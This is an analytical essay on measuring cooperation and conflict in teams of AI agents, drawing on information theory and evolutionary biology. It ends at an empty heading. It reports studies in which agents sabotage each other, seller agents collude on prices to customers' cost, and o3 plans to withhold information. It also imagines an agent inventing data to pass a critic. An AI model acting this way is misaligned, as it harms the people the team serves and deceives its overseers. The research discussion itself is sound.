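*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for synergy among language models in a task that they usually fail if they all behave identically. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, see each other's guesses, or find out how many agents are playing.

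The instructions recommend repeatedly guessing the middle of the remaining range. If all ten agents do exactly that, they all guess the same number, so the total is always a multiple of ten. With a target of 137, the group would swing between 130 and 140 indefinitely. To succeed, the agents have to start behaving differently from each other.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the instructions for the game. In the persona condition, each also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. In the theory-of-mind condition, agents had personas and were also told to consider what the others might guess and to complement it. Riedl then sorted the guesses into high and low and applied three tests:

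- the whole-minus-parts score, with the group's error as its signal;
- pairwise synergy, which is information about two agents' next guesses that only their current guesses taken together provide;
- triplet information, or how well three agents' current guesses predict the group's next error.

Each test compares the real data with shuffled versions of it. In the table, a small p-value means the combined results of the 200 groups would be unlikely if the true median were zero.

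| Test | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-parts score above zero, p-value | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Triplet information above zero, p-value | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that the theory-of-mind prompt turned a collection of individuals into a collective. The third row supports this in one sense, since only the groups given that prompt moved in a way that their members' guesses predicted. But a third agent added almost nothing to the best pair's prediction, which Riedl takes as a sign of alignment and redundancy. These groups became more coordinated, but the first two rows show weaker evidence of synergy for them than for any other groups, including those with no special prompt.

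On the whole-minus-parts test, only about 3.5% of individual runs (roughly 21 of 600) reached a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 30 or so expected by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled all the runs with Fisher's method, the p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of the p-values, so many results that lean slightly the same way can produce a very small pooled value. For example, if all 600 runs had a p-value of 0.25, none would be significant, but the pooled value would still be below 10⁻¹⁶.

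The pooled result therefore suggests a weak effect across many runs rather than a strong effect in a few. The sizes of the scores are consistent with this. After Riedl removed steady time trends and corrected for the bias of short runs, the median score was 0.07 bits, and more than a quarter of runs scored below zero. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model whose groups mostly failed, nearly the same share of runs was significant (3.3%), but the pooled p-value was 1, so the share of significant runs is almost uninformative by itself.

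A slight lean can also come from a flaw in the comparison. Shuffling the rounds removes any influence the agents have on each other, but it also removes each agent's tendency to build on its own last guess. Riedl corrected for this by subtracting the behaviour of a simple program that always guesses the middle of its range, and the median stayed above zero, at 0.11 bits. The pooled lean also remained when Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two. The lean is therefore probably real, but too small to establish whether any particular group is a collective, which a principal with one team would want to know.

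Pairwise synergy is more doubtful. Its outcome is a pair of future guesses, so it resembles the third row of the first table, where two unrelated agents appear to have 1 bit of synergy. Both redundancy definitions that Riedl used have this flaw. Two agents that never affect each other could therefore pass the test just because each tends to repeat itself.

Riedl's stricter checks with three levels of guess gave conflicting results. The plain and persona groups had significant pairwise synergy after time trends were removed, but the theory-of-mind groups did not (p = 0.991). Only the theory-of-mind groups had it after the simple program's behaviour was removed (p = 0.025). Riedl reasonably considers the second check the better test of coordination, but 0.025 is modest evidence after so many tests.

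Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Riedl also tested whether synergy helped groups within each condition, measuring it over only the first ten rounds because groups that fail play for longer and have more time to develop it. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but they did in combination (β = 0.24, p = 0.014), with each increasing the other's benefit by 27%. This makes sense for the game, in which agents need to make different guesses while pursuing the same total. A test of whether the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by increasing synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). All of these results come from one task, which Riedl chose because it rewards complementary behaviour.

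Thinking about the other agents could also backfire. Agents running on Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in endless loops when a guess of 8 had been too low and 9 too high, because they didn't settle on the explanation that the others' guesses had changed. Riedl stopped the loops by instructing agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once.

### Integrated information in human groups

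Neuroscientists developed a similar measure to study consciousness. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems* (Balduzzi and Tononi, 2008) defines integrated information, or phi (Φ), as the information a system generates through interactions among its elements, beyond what its parts generate independently. A digital camera's millions of light sensors can record an enormous number of different images, but the camera's phi is zero because no sensor affects another.

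Engel and Malone (2017), in *Integrated Information as a Metric for Group Interaction*, applied the idea to groups of people. The version they used for small groups is

Φ = *I*(*X*; *X*′) − *I*(*M*₁; *M*₁′) − *I*(*M*₂; *M*₂′)

where *X* is the present state of the whole group, *X*′ is its state a moment later, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the two subgroups that depend on each other least. Phi is high if the group's past predicts its future much better than each subgroup's past predicts that subgroup's own future.

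Engel and Malone calculated phi for 68 groups of four people who had taken a collective-intelligence test, some talking face to face and others typing. They used only records of who was speaking or who had sent each message. For the face-to-face groups, they compared each moment with the one two seconds later. That delay gave the highest average phi and is about the time a person takes to hear something and reply. Phi correlated with collective intelligence at 0.40 in the face-to-face groups and 0.35 in the groups that typed. Each correlation was only just significant (p = 0.047 and 0.035), but the combined evidence was stronger (p = 0.003).

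This result is useful because an observer could calculate phi while a group is still working, without giving the group any tests. It is less clear what phi adds to a simple measure of how equally members take turns, since a person who never speaks can't contribute to phi. Engel and Malone list equal participation among the alternatives that future studies should compare with phi.

Their second study covered 999 Wikipedia articles and recorded which editor made each change. Groups that produced better articles had higher phi, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.07 to 0.13 depending on the period. After they allowed for the number of editors and edits, articles in the highest quality class did not have significantly higher phi than those in the lowest. The calculation did not use the content of the edits, so it could not distinguish editors who kept undoing each other's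 changes from editors who built on each other's work, since both respond to each other.

Phi can also be negative, for the same reason as the whole-minus-parts score. If two people strictly take turns to speak, the pair's present predicts the pair's future perfectly (1 bit), but each person's present also predicts that person's own future perfectly (1 bit each), so phi is 1 − 2 = −1. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* (Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues, 2025) uses a corrected version that adds back the smallest amount of information that any part's present gives about any part's future. For the two speakers this is 1 bit, which raises phi to 0. A score of 0 is easier to interpret than −1, but perfect turn-taking still doesn't count as integration.

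### Groups that predict their own future

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, use the same mathematics to find out which collections of things are individuals. They define an individual as an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future. It doesn't need a membrane, shared genes or the ability to replicate, so a group of AI agents could qualify. If *S* is the group's present state, *S*′ its next state and *E* the present state of its environment, they distinguish:

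- organismal individuality, *I*(*S*′; *S*), how well the group's present predicts its future;
- colonial individuality, *I*(*S*′; *S* | *E*), how much the group's present adds for someone who already knows its environment;
- environmental determination, *I*(*S*′; *E* | *S*), how much the environment adds for someone who already knows the group.

Suppose a team is equally likely to start with either of two plans, and its customer is equally likely to approve or object. If the team keeps its plan regardless, its organismal and colonial individuality are both 1 bit and environmental determination is 0. If it switches plans whenever the customer objects, its next plan is the exclusive-or of its present plan and the customer's reaction. Organismal individuality then falls to 0, while colonial individuality and environmental determination are both 1 bit. *The Information Theory of Individuality*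 (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014), which presents an earlier version of the theory, also gives exclusive-or as the standard example of such joint dependence. The responsive team probably serves the customer better, so a low organismal score is not a sign of poor teamwork.

The theory doesn't determine where a group's boundary lies. Krakauer and colleagues show that adding parts never lowers organismal or colonial individuality, so the score won't fall even if an observer includes a second, unrelated team. They suggest that setting a boundary would require some penalty for size.

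Rajpal and colleagues divide organismal individuality by the number of members, which has side effects. An agent that preserves one bit of information over time scores 1. Two unrelated agents of this kind have 2 bits in total, so they also score 1. Ten perfect copies of one such agent have only 1 bit in total, so the group scores 0.1, lower than any of its members alone.

Copies also raise the question of how many agents there are. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026), a study of patterns in simple computer-generated worlds, points out that two exact copies have the same content, so "no information-theoretic property of their contents tells them apart". It therefore defines separation through interventions. For AI agents, an experimenter could change what one copy has read and see whether the others behave differently. If they don't, the copies had been agreeing without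 affecting each other.

### Opponents can be closely integrated

Suppose a pursuer and an evader move between two rooms. In each round, the pursuer goes to the room where the evader was in the previous round, and the evader goes to the room where the pursuer was not.

| Round | Pursuer | Evader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Caught |
| 2 | Left | Right | Escaped |
| 3 | Right | Right | Caught |
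| 4 | Right | Left | Escaped |
| 5 | Left | Left | Caught |

The pursuer and the evader each stay put half the time and move half the time, so neither agent's position alone gives any information about where that agent will be next. But the two positions together predict both of the next ones. Phi is therefore 2 bits, the highest possible value for two agents with two positions each. The pair's organismal individuality is also 2 bits, or 1 bit per member, while each agent alone scores 0. By these measures, the pair carries information that neither agent carries alone.

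Two security guards following an agreed rota could leave exactly the same record as the pursuer and evader. Every measure calculated from the record would then be the same for both pairs, although the guards are cooperating and the pursuer and evader have opposed interests. Integration shows that agents are coupled, meaning that what one does depends on what the other did, but it doesn't show whether they are cooperating.

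Rajpal and colleagues found something similar in a much richer system, a simulated ecosystem in which species reproduce, mutate and affect each other's chances of reproducing. They ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of several mutation rates. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species had higher individuality per member than single species did. In groups of six, this higher individuality accompanied very uneven interactions, which included a prominent predator and prey. When they made every interaction equally strong, no organisation appeared beyond pairs. They describe the groups as cooperating because the populations persist together, and they cite earlier work in which interactions in this model became more mutually beneficial over time. But a group can persist partly because some members eat others, and Queller and Strassmann would class a predator and its prey as competitors.

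Agents that sabotage each other would probably be closely coupled too. In Anthropic's experiment with three agents rewriting one program, each attack gave its target a reason to respond. An observer who measured only the timing of their actions could mistake the fight for teamwork. Interventions wouldn't distinguish conflict from cooperation either, because moving the evader to another room changes where the pursuer goes next, just as moving one guard might make the other adjust.

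A low measurement can be more informative than a high one. If changing any one agent's behavior has no effect on the others, the agents are neither helping nor obstructing each other, so they should score low on both cooperation and internal conflict. Passive observation is less reliable than this kind of intervention, because agents that receive the same feedback can change their behavior in similar ways without interacting. Riedl's ten agents, for example, all learned after every round whether the total was too high or too low.

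*Community First Theory* links information directly to organismality. It studies a population of *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled swimming organism, whose members are genetically identical but differ in how closely their movements are coupled to those of other cells. It calls these differences "conflicts of informational interest" and places the population partway between a society and an organism. The differences aren't conflicts under Bourke's definition, because moving differently or carrying different information doesn't set the interests of genetically identical cells against each other. The two connector agents likewise know different things, and both may have only the goal of finding out whether the right part arrived.

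## Can these measures place a group of agents on the two axes?

The two guards can leave the same record as the pursuer and evader, so no measure calculated from the record alone can place either pair on Queller and Strassmann's plane. Placing a group there requires one score for how much the agents contribute to a common result and another for how much they act against each other because their interests differ. Some candidate measures can supply one of these scores, but none can supply both.

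### Which measure belongs to which axis

| Measure | Axis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained by pooling private facts | Cooperation | Members with a common goal succeed only by using each other's facts |
| Gain over the same agents working apart, at equal budget | Cooperation | It isolates what the group adds, though conflict can also lower it |
| Merged changes to files that several agents share | Cooperation | Agents that stay apart get no credit |
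| Interference between compatible tasks | Cooperation, in reverse | The damage serves nobody's interests |
| Collective-intelligence factor | Cooperation, at best | It may only measure how able the members are |
| Deliberate obstruction per encounter | Conflict | An agent blocks another's work to get its own result |
| Collective alignment; gap between ideal and maximal welfare | Potential conflict | Both depend on what agents prefer, not on what they do |
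| Price of anarchy | Neither | It can be bad without any conflict and perfect with a lot |
| Coopetition index; effective team size | Neither | Both depend on whether agents are interchangeable |
| Synergy; phi; influence of messages | Neither | Teammates and opponents both respond to each other |
| Equality of results | Neither | Everyone can do equally badly |

Potential conflict needs a separate label because Queller and Strassmann's axis measures only actual conflict. An observer can report potential conflict beside the conflict score, just as biologists compare workers' relatedness with how many of them lay eggs.

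Neither the number of messages agents send nor the similarity of their behaviour is a measure of cooperation. In the clinic scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues built, teams of Opus 5 agents succeeded with 81.0% of urgent patients when they couldn't message each other and 69.5% when they could. The teams that couldn't message still shared the clinic's calendar and patient notes, which may have been enough to coordinate. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

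For conflict, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests counting how often agents with competing interests reach an impasse, and recording whether they resolve it by negotiation or coercion. With the count alone, a dispute that one agent ends by locking out the others would look the same as one that ends in agreement.

### Why one number is not enough

Subtracting conflict from cooperation to get a single number can give very different groups the same score. Suppose the members of one team take 80% of their opportunities to help each other and obstruct each other in 70% of their encounters, while the members of another take 10% of their opportunities to help and never obstruct anyone. Both teams score 0.1. The first is like a city in Queller and Strassmann's scheme and needs a way to settle disputes. The second is more like the Moltbook agents,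 which seldom replied to each other, and its members need a reason to work together.

### One team in three conditions

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how two scores would work. An observer watches a team of three coding agents for four hours in each of three conditions. In the first, the agents build separate, compatible features. In the second, they have the same features to build but only enough computing budget for two of them. In the third, each agent has instructions to rewrite the whole program in a different language.

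The cooperation score is the share of opportunities to help that agents take, such as answering a teammate's question about an interface in time to be useful. An encounter occurs when one agent finds another's work in its way. The conflict score is the share of encounters in which the agent knowingly blocks or undoes that work without consent.

| Condition | Help given / opportunities | Cooperation | Obstructions / encounters | Conflict |
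|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible tasks | 40 / 50 | 0.80 | 1 / 20 | 0.05 |
| Scarce budget | 28 / 40 | 0.70 | 18 / 30 | 0.60 |
| Exclusive instructions | 1 / 10 | 0.10 | 45 / 60 | 0.75 |

Queller and Strassmann don't say where one region ends and the next begins, so the observer has to choose. With both dividing lines at 0.5, the three points fall in three different regions:

| | Conflict below 0.5 | Conflict above 0.5 |
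|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation above 0.5** | Organisms: compatible tasks (0.80, 0.05) | Societies: scarce budget (0.70, 0.60) |
| **Cooperation below 0.5** | Simple groups: no condition | Competitors: exclusive instructions (0.10, 0.75) |

A principal who wants a single verdict on the team has to combine the conditions somehow, and the method determines the verdict.

| Method | Cooperation | Conflict | Region |
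|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each condition | 0.53 | 0.47 | Organisms |
| All events counted together | 0.69 | 0.58 | Societies |
| Worst score on each axis | 0.10 | 0.75 | Competitors |
| 90% compatible, 8% scarce, 2% exclusive | 0.78 | 0.11 | Organisms |
| 10% compatible, 80% scarce, 10% exclusive | 0.65 | 0.56 | Societies |
| 50% compatible, 50% exclusive | 0.45 | 0.40 | Simple groups |

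The first two methods both take averages but disagree because agents that are fighting get in each other's way more often. More than half of all encounters come from the third condition, so it dominates the conflict score when the observer counts all events together. The equal-weight result is also fragile, since moving the conflict line from 0.5 to 0.45 would change the group's classification from team to society.

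The last row is the most misleading. A team that cooperates closely half the time and fights the other half comes out as a simple group, whose members mostly leave each other alone, although the team never behaved that way. Of all possible weightings of the three conditions, about 45% make the team an organism, 31% competitors, 16% a society and 7% a simple group.

Taking the worst score is close to the standard that Díaz‐Muñoz and colleagues propose, which requires an organism to maintain high cooperation and low conflict in widely different contexts. This method needs no weights, but its result depends on which conditions the observer tries. If the observer had not tried the exclusive instructions, the worst scores would be 0.70 for cooperation and 0.60 for conflict, and the team would be classed as a society. The lowest cooperation and the highest conflict can also come from different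 conditions, in which case the resulting point doesn't match the team's scores in any condition tested.

It is therefore better to report all three points, and to test any combined verdict with many sets of weights. Paliskara and colleagues ran a similar test on their scores, which depend on the values they assigned to users' jobs. They rescored the same runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the jobs in the same order of priority. A single Sonnet 5 coordinator beat a team in 20 of 25 shared-budget scenarios with the original values, and in 19 to 22 with nearly all of the random sets. Their comparison therefore holds up under different values, but the verdict on the invented team would change with the weights.

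### Choosing the time and the conditions

An observer should settle three things before calculating either score: how long to watch, which conditions to include and who belongs to the group.

The length of observation matters because the level of conflict can change over time. In the example, suppose the agents with exclusive instructions have 48 of their 60 encounters in the first hour, with 44 obstructions, and then agree to a truce. Their conflict score would be 0.92 for the first hour and 0.08 for the other three. Models settle disputes at different speeds, so the choice of hours can also change which of two models looks more peaceful.

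*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) clearly shows the effect of the conditions. It tested 41 open-weight models on six games from behavioural economics. In one, each player's reward depends on the lowest effort that anyone makes, and 64% of the results were close to the best for everyone. In another, players share a pool of tokens that grows if they leave it alone, and only 0.5% of the results were close to the best. An observer who used only one of these two games would conclude that the models cooperate well or badly depending on which game it was.

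A high score in one game may reflect only a model's tendency to pick large numbers. Some of the smallest models chose almost the maximum effort in the first game, which looks like ideal cooperation, but they also took almost as many tokens as they could from the shared pool. In a third game, where players could prevent a disaster by giving about 1.25 tokens each per round, they gave around nine. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these models don't distinguish between the games and default to extreme choices.

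### Who counts as inside

The sellers' agents in Anthropic's price experiment all paid the same wholesale price of 10. Sellers in this position normally undercut each other until the price is close to what they paid. But in the first round, one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and they soon agreed on minimum prices.

Whether this is good teamwork depends on who is in the group. Suppose 80 customers value the product at 20 and another 20 value it at 12. All the numbers in this example are invented except the wholesale price. A customer's gain is the product's value to them minus the price.

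| | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, price 10 | 0 | 840 | 840 |
| Agreed minimum price of 15 | 400 | 400 | 800 |

If the group contains only the sellers' agents, cooperation has raised its result from 0 to 400. If it also includes the customers, its total has fallen by 40 because 20 people no longer buy the product, and the sellers have gained 400 at the other customers' expense. Adding the sellers' principals wouldn't reveal the problem, because each agent is maximising profit, as its principal asked.

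Moving the boundary to include the customers doesn't correct the conflict score either, because nobody blocks or undoes a customer's work and the obstruction rate stays at zero. The observer has to measure the harm to customers by comparing what they pay with what they would pay if the sellers competed. The observer could report this as a third number beside the sellers' two scores.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* classifies failures partly by how people intend a system to behave, and uses "collusion" for cooperation in settings where we don't want it, such as markets. We can't tell what a market is for from the agents' behaviour, so a person has to decide. It is best to decide before seeing the scores, because otherwise anyone who wants a group to look cooperative can leave out the people it harms.

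### Agents built to disagree

Some designers set agents against each other on purpose. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for financial analysis whose agents have "common goals, but opposing incentives". A planner pushes for completeness, an executor for a practical solution and a critic for correctness. The planner sets the criteria for success before any work starts, and the user approves the plan. The agents that write code can't approve it, and a critic can reject it and make them try again.

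The work needed at least one retry in 392 of 522 sessions with real users. Counting every rejection as an obstruction would make these agents appear to be in almost constant conflict.

But rejecting another agent's work is conflict only if the two agents are working toward different outcomes. In one session, a critic rejected data extracted from some healthcare invoices because it lacked the invoice numbers, and the team needed four attempts to get them. Both the writer and the critic were supposed to deliver data that met the agreed criteria, so the rejection helped the writer do its job. When a worker bee kills another worker's egg, by contrast, the two workers have different interests in whose sons the colony raises.

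A team like this could still develop real conflict. A writer under pressure to finish might invent the missing invoice numbers to get past the critic, or a critic under pressure to find faults might reject good work. An observer should count both as conflict, and count rejections that follow the agreed criteria as contributions to the result. To apply this rule, the observer needs to know how often critics reject valid work, which Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge they couldn't measure.

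Another way to test whether opposition contributes to the result is to remove it. On a task with a known discrepancy of $40, the team found the right answer in 18 of 20 trials, and a single agent found it in 6 of 10. This is weak evidence that the critics helped, because there were few trials and the single agent also lacked the team's other specialists and spent less time. In a separate test, the single agent checked its own work after five correct answers and changed three to wrong ones. A critic that didn't do the work may be more reliable than self-checking. A fair test of the critics' effect would run the same team with and without them.

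### How to test the scores

A score called "cooperation" may not measure cooperation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that terms such as "team work" have human connotations that a simulation may not justify. The standard checks for this in social science are whether different measures of the same concept agree (convergent validity) and whether measures of different concepts agree less (discriminant validity).

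Existing AI benchmarks often fail these checks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias, often ranked the models quite differently. In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. Agreement was especially likely between benchmarks that used a language model as the judge. All the benchmarks used single-turn tasks, so the study doesn't test any measure of agent groups, but the same problem could easily affect them. If one model judges both whether agents helped and whether they obstructed each other, its scoring tendencies could make the two scores move together.

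To guard against this, an observer could measure each axis both with automatic records and with a judge. The two cooperation scores should rank a varied set of teams in much the same order, and so should the two conflict scores. A cooperation score and a conflict score should agree less closely, even when they come from the same judge. They will probably be somewhat negatively correlated, since agents that are fighting have less reason to help each other. But if the conflict score were always high when the cooperation score was low, the second axis would add no information.

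An experimenter can also change the agents' goals and skill separately. Changing a team's instructions from compatible to mutually exclusive should greatly raise its conflict score without affecting how well each agent does the same jobs alone. Giving the agents less time to reason should make them worse at the jobs but have little effect on conflict. The experimenter should use the same model throughout. Anthropic found that models with the same clashing instructions differed greatly in how they settled the dispute, so swapping models would change how readily the agents fight as well as how skilled they are.

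The measures in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* are independent by definition, but this doesn't guarantee that estimates from real agents will be.

No published study appears to have run all these tests on groups of AI agents. The closest, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), separates willingness to help from skill. Ten copies of a model had 20 rounds to complete tasks, each needing four pieces of information that other agents might hold. Requesting and sending information were free, the sender kept its own copy, and all the agents had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. In one version, software made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to send the requested information. In another, software answered all the requests, so the agents only had to ask for the right information and submit finished tasks.

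The researchers also tried three remedies: paying agents a small amount for each piece of information they shared, giving them explicit instructions on what to do, and hiding information such as the other agents' revenues. The table includes the first two, which are most relevant to the difference between willingness and skill. Its first three columns of figures show output as a percentage of perfect play, and the last two show increases over the model's normal output.

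| Model | Normal play | Requests automated | Answers automated | Payment | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | +190.7% | +82.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | +74.5% | +99.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | +19.6% | +25.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | +9.6% | +20.6% |

The first three models, all from 2025, did well when they only had to ask for information but badly when they had to send it, so Yadav and colleagues conclude that the models lacked cooperation rather than skill. If so, rewarding them for sharing should help more than telling them what to do, but this was true only of o3. However, the instructions addressed cooperation as well as skill, because they told agents to send information to anyone who asked.

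Two of the study's measures of cooperation also rank the models differently. In normal play, o3-mini sent truthful answers to 94.6% of requests, the second-highest rate of the eight models, yet it had the second-lowest output when software made the requests. Across all eight models, the two measures have a rank correlation of only 0.43, which could easily arise by chance in so small a sample.

The study has no separate measure of conflict. More than a third of o3's private reasoning contained explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it, although o3 gained nothing by withholding. Since no agent's interests were at stake, this withholding belongs on the cooperation axis as a failure to help. Counting it as obstruction would wrongly place it on the conflict axis.

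Kumar and colleagues found that behaviour in their games predicted how well teams of the same models wrote scientific reports on a shared budget, even after allowing for the models' size and scores on three tests of ability. But models that made more effort in the first game wrote reports that were more accurate, less complete and lower in quality. If all six games measured a single tendency to cooperate, their results should agree more often.

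Only one game predicted all three outcomes in the same direction. In that game, players take units from a shared pool to improve their own work, and models that took more wrote worse reports. But everyone does best if each player takes 6 units out of a possible 10, so taking less is not always more cooperative. This makes the result hard to place on the axis.

*COOP²* (2026) evaluates cooperation separately from final performance in 36 settings that differ in environment, model, team size and how the agents communicate. It doesn't vary the agents' goals, so it can't show whether a conflict score would change if the goals did.

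## Do the biological criteria hold when the parts do not reproduce?

Changing agents' goals is a good test of a conflict score only if the observer knows what each agent stands to gain or lose. Biologists can work this out from fitness. A worker bee has an interest in laying eggs, whether or not she wants sons, if genes for laying would leave more copies than genes for abstaining when nobody interfered. Biologists can also compare one bee's gain with another's loss in a single unit, offspring weighted by relatedness.

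Some biologists define cooperation in terms of fitness. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) call a trait cooperative only if it benefits another individual and evolved at least partly because of that benefit. Pollinators, for example, visit flowers for food and carry pollen between plants only incidentally, so carrying pollen wouldn't count as cooperation. An AI agent that keeps tidy notes for its own use may incidentally help its teammates too, but it has no evolutionary history that could show whether it keeps the notes partly because they help others.

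### Selection between groups and within them

Some biologists identify organisms by looking at selection directly, without judging how the parts behave. Gardner and Grafen, in *Capturing the superorganism*, ask when it is justified to treat a group as an individual with adaptations of its own. They start from George Price's equation for how natural selection changes the average of an inherited score *p*, which might be 1 for animals that carry a certain gene and 0 for the rest:

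Expected change in average *p* = Cov(*w*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + average over groups of Cov(*w*ᵢⱼ, *p*ᵢⱼ)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the expected number of surviving offspring of individual *j* in group *i*, divided by the average for the whole population, and *w*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ are the averages for group *i*. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high where the other is low. The first term measures selection between groups and the second measures selection within them.

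The table gives invented numbers for two groups of four animals, some of which help their groupmates.

| Group | Members | Offspring per helper | Offspring per non-helper | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 helpers, 1 non-helper | 1.25 | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| B | 1 helper, 3 non-helpers | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Group A has 0.3 more offspring per animal than the overall average, and its share of helpers is 0.25 higher than average. Group B is below average by the same amounts, so the between-group term is 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075. Within each group, helpers have 0.2 fewer offspring than non-helpers, so the within-group term is −0.2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or −0.0375. The two terms add up to 0.0375, so helpers increase from 50% to 53.75% of the population, even though they have fewer offspring than the non-helpers in their own group.

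Some biologists have used "superorganism" for any group in which selection between groups outweighs selection within them. Gardner and Grafen require that there be no selection within groups. To justify this, they treat each group as an agent that chooses its traits to maximise its reproductive success, then check whether this correctly predicts which genes will spread. One of their six checks is that no new gene should spread if every group is already doing as well as it can. Suppose that groups do best when all their members help, and that every member already helps. If an animal can still leave more offspring by not helping, a gene for not helping will spread and the prediction will be wrong.

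All six checks succeed for clonal groups, because *p* doesn't vary among animals with the same genes. Four succeed when something, such as policing, gives every member of a group the same expected number of offspring. The other two can then fail, because a better group trait may require genes that never occur together in one group. If members differ in both their genes and their expected number of offspring, none of the checks is sure to succeed. No real species has exactly zero selection within groups, so Gardner and Grafen accept groups where such selection has a negligible effect, and suggest that honeybee colonies may qualify. Gardner (2017) includes this allowance in his definition of group adaptation.

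The biological case most like a team of AI agents is a colony whose workers never breed. *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality* (Twyman and Gardner, 2026) extends the test to colonies with one queen and any number of sterile workers. Only queens have offspring, so selection acts entirely between colonies. If the queen's genes determine what the colony does, all six checks succeed. If the workers' genes have some control, the expected link between a colony's success and genetic change is guaranteed only when the workers are related to the queen. Otherwise, a colony could thrive because of its workers' genes without passing any of them on. Sterile parts can therefore belong to an organism, but in this theory something related to them still has to reproduce.

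### A team that leaves no offspring

Most AI agents stop when their task ends and leave no copies. Each has zero offspring, and the average is also zero, so *w*, an agent's offspring divided by the average, is undefined. An observer could set both terms of the test to zero because nothing varies, but then any collection of things that do not reproduce would pass, including a pile of stones and the three agents that sabotaged each other over one program.

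The terms do have values when someone copies agents selectively. Suppose a company runs 100 teams whose members have slightly different instructions, then starts the next round with copies of the best performers. Let *p* be 1 for agents whose instructions tell them to share their notes and 0 for the rest. If the company copies whole teams, all the members of a team leave the same number of copies and the within-group term is zero. If it ranks agents individually, an agent that keeps its notes to itself may outrank its teammates, and the term may not be zero. The same agents doing the same work could therefore pass or fail depending on how the company chooses which to copy.

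Meeting the biological criteria wouldn't guarantee good teamwork. Giving every member the same reward for the team's result resembles copying whole teams, because no agent gains by outdoing a teammate. But in an experiment by He and colleagues, agents trained this way produced a smaller share of correct reports.

Teams can also succeed for reasons unrelated to teamwork. For example, a company might copy a team because it runs on a stronger model. Gardner and Grafen discuss a similar problem in biology. If some groups happen to contain more animals with good eyesight, part of the selection for eyesight counts as selection between groups, even if the animals never interact. Another method, contextual analysis, counts as group selection only the effect that a group's character has on its members' fitness. *Group adaptation, formal darwinism and contextual analysis* re-examines when Gardner and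 Grafen's checks hold, so biologists haven't settled how to apply the test.

One part of the theory does carry over to AI agents. Gardner and Grafen write that the choice of goal for the imagined group agent is "largely arbitrary", and that they chose reproductive success to match earlier work. An observer could instead choose a finished program as the goal, and divide what the team achieved by the best it could have achieved. Paliskara and colleagues' "share of the best possible value" is a measure of this kind. But Gardner and Grafen distinguish how close a group comes to its best result from whether selection has adapted it to pursue that result, because a trait can help a group by accident and an adaptation can fall well short of the best. A high score therefore shows that a team of agents does well, but it does not show that anything has shaped its members to work together.

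### The clock objection

The cooperation and conflict axes might still be useful for AI agents even if the selection test doesn't apply. One reason to doubt this is that Queller and Strassmann's later definition of an organism requires parts that "have evolved" to cooperate. They also distinguish their organisms, which reflect the result of selection, from Darwinian individuals, the units on which selection acts. On this reading, a team that an engineer has just assembled can't be an organism.

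A more awkward objection is that a clock seems to meet the criteria very well, since its wheels all contribute to telling the time and never work against each other. The theologian William Paley compared organisms to watches and concluded that both must have had a designer. A project description from the John Templeton Foundation recalls his argument and agrees that "like the watch, organisms consist of cooperative parts", but adds that the cooperation in organisms had to evolve. If only cooperation and conflict matter, any well-made machine qualifies as an organism, and learning that a team of AI agents is in the organism corner tells us very little.

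The clock's parts also work together without any incentive to cheat. West and colleagues describe the central problem of cooperation as the threat from cheats, which benefit from others' work without contributing. A honeybee colony has low conflict despite this threat. Coding agents that all work for one principal may never have had anything to gain by cheating, so their good behaviour is a smaller achievement, and it may not last if they come to benefit from cheating.

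### Why a team might still qualify

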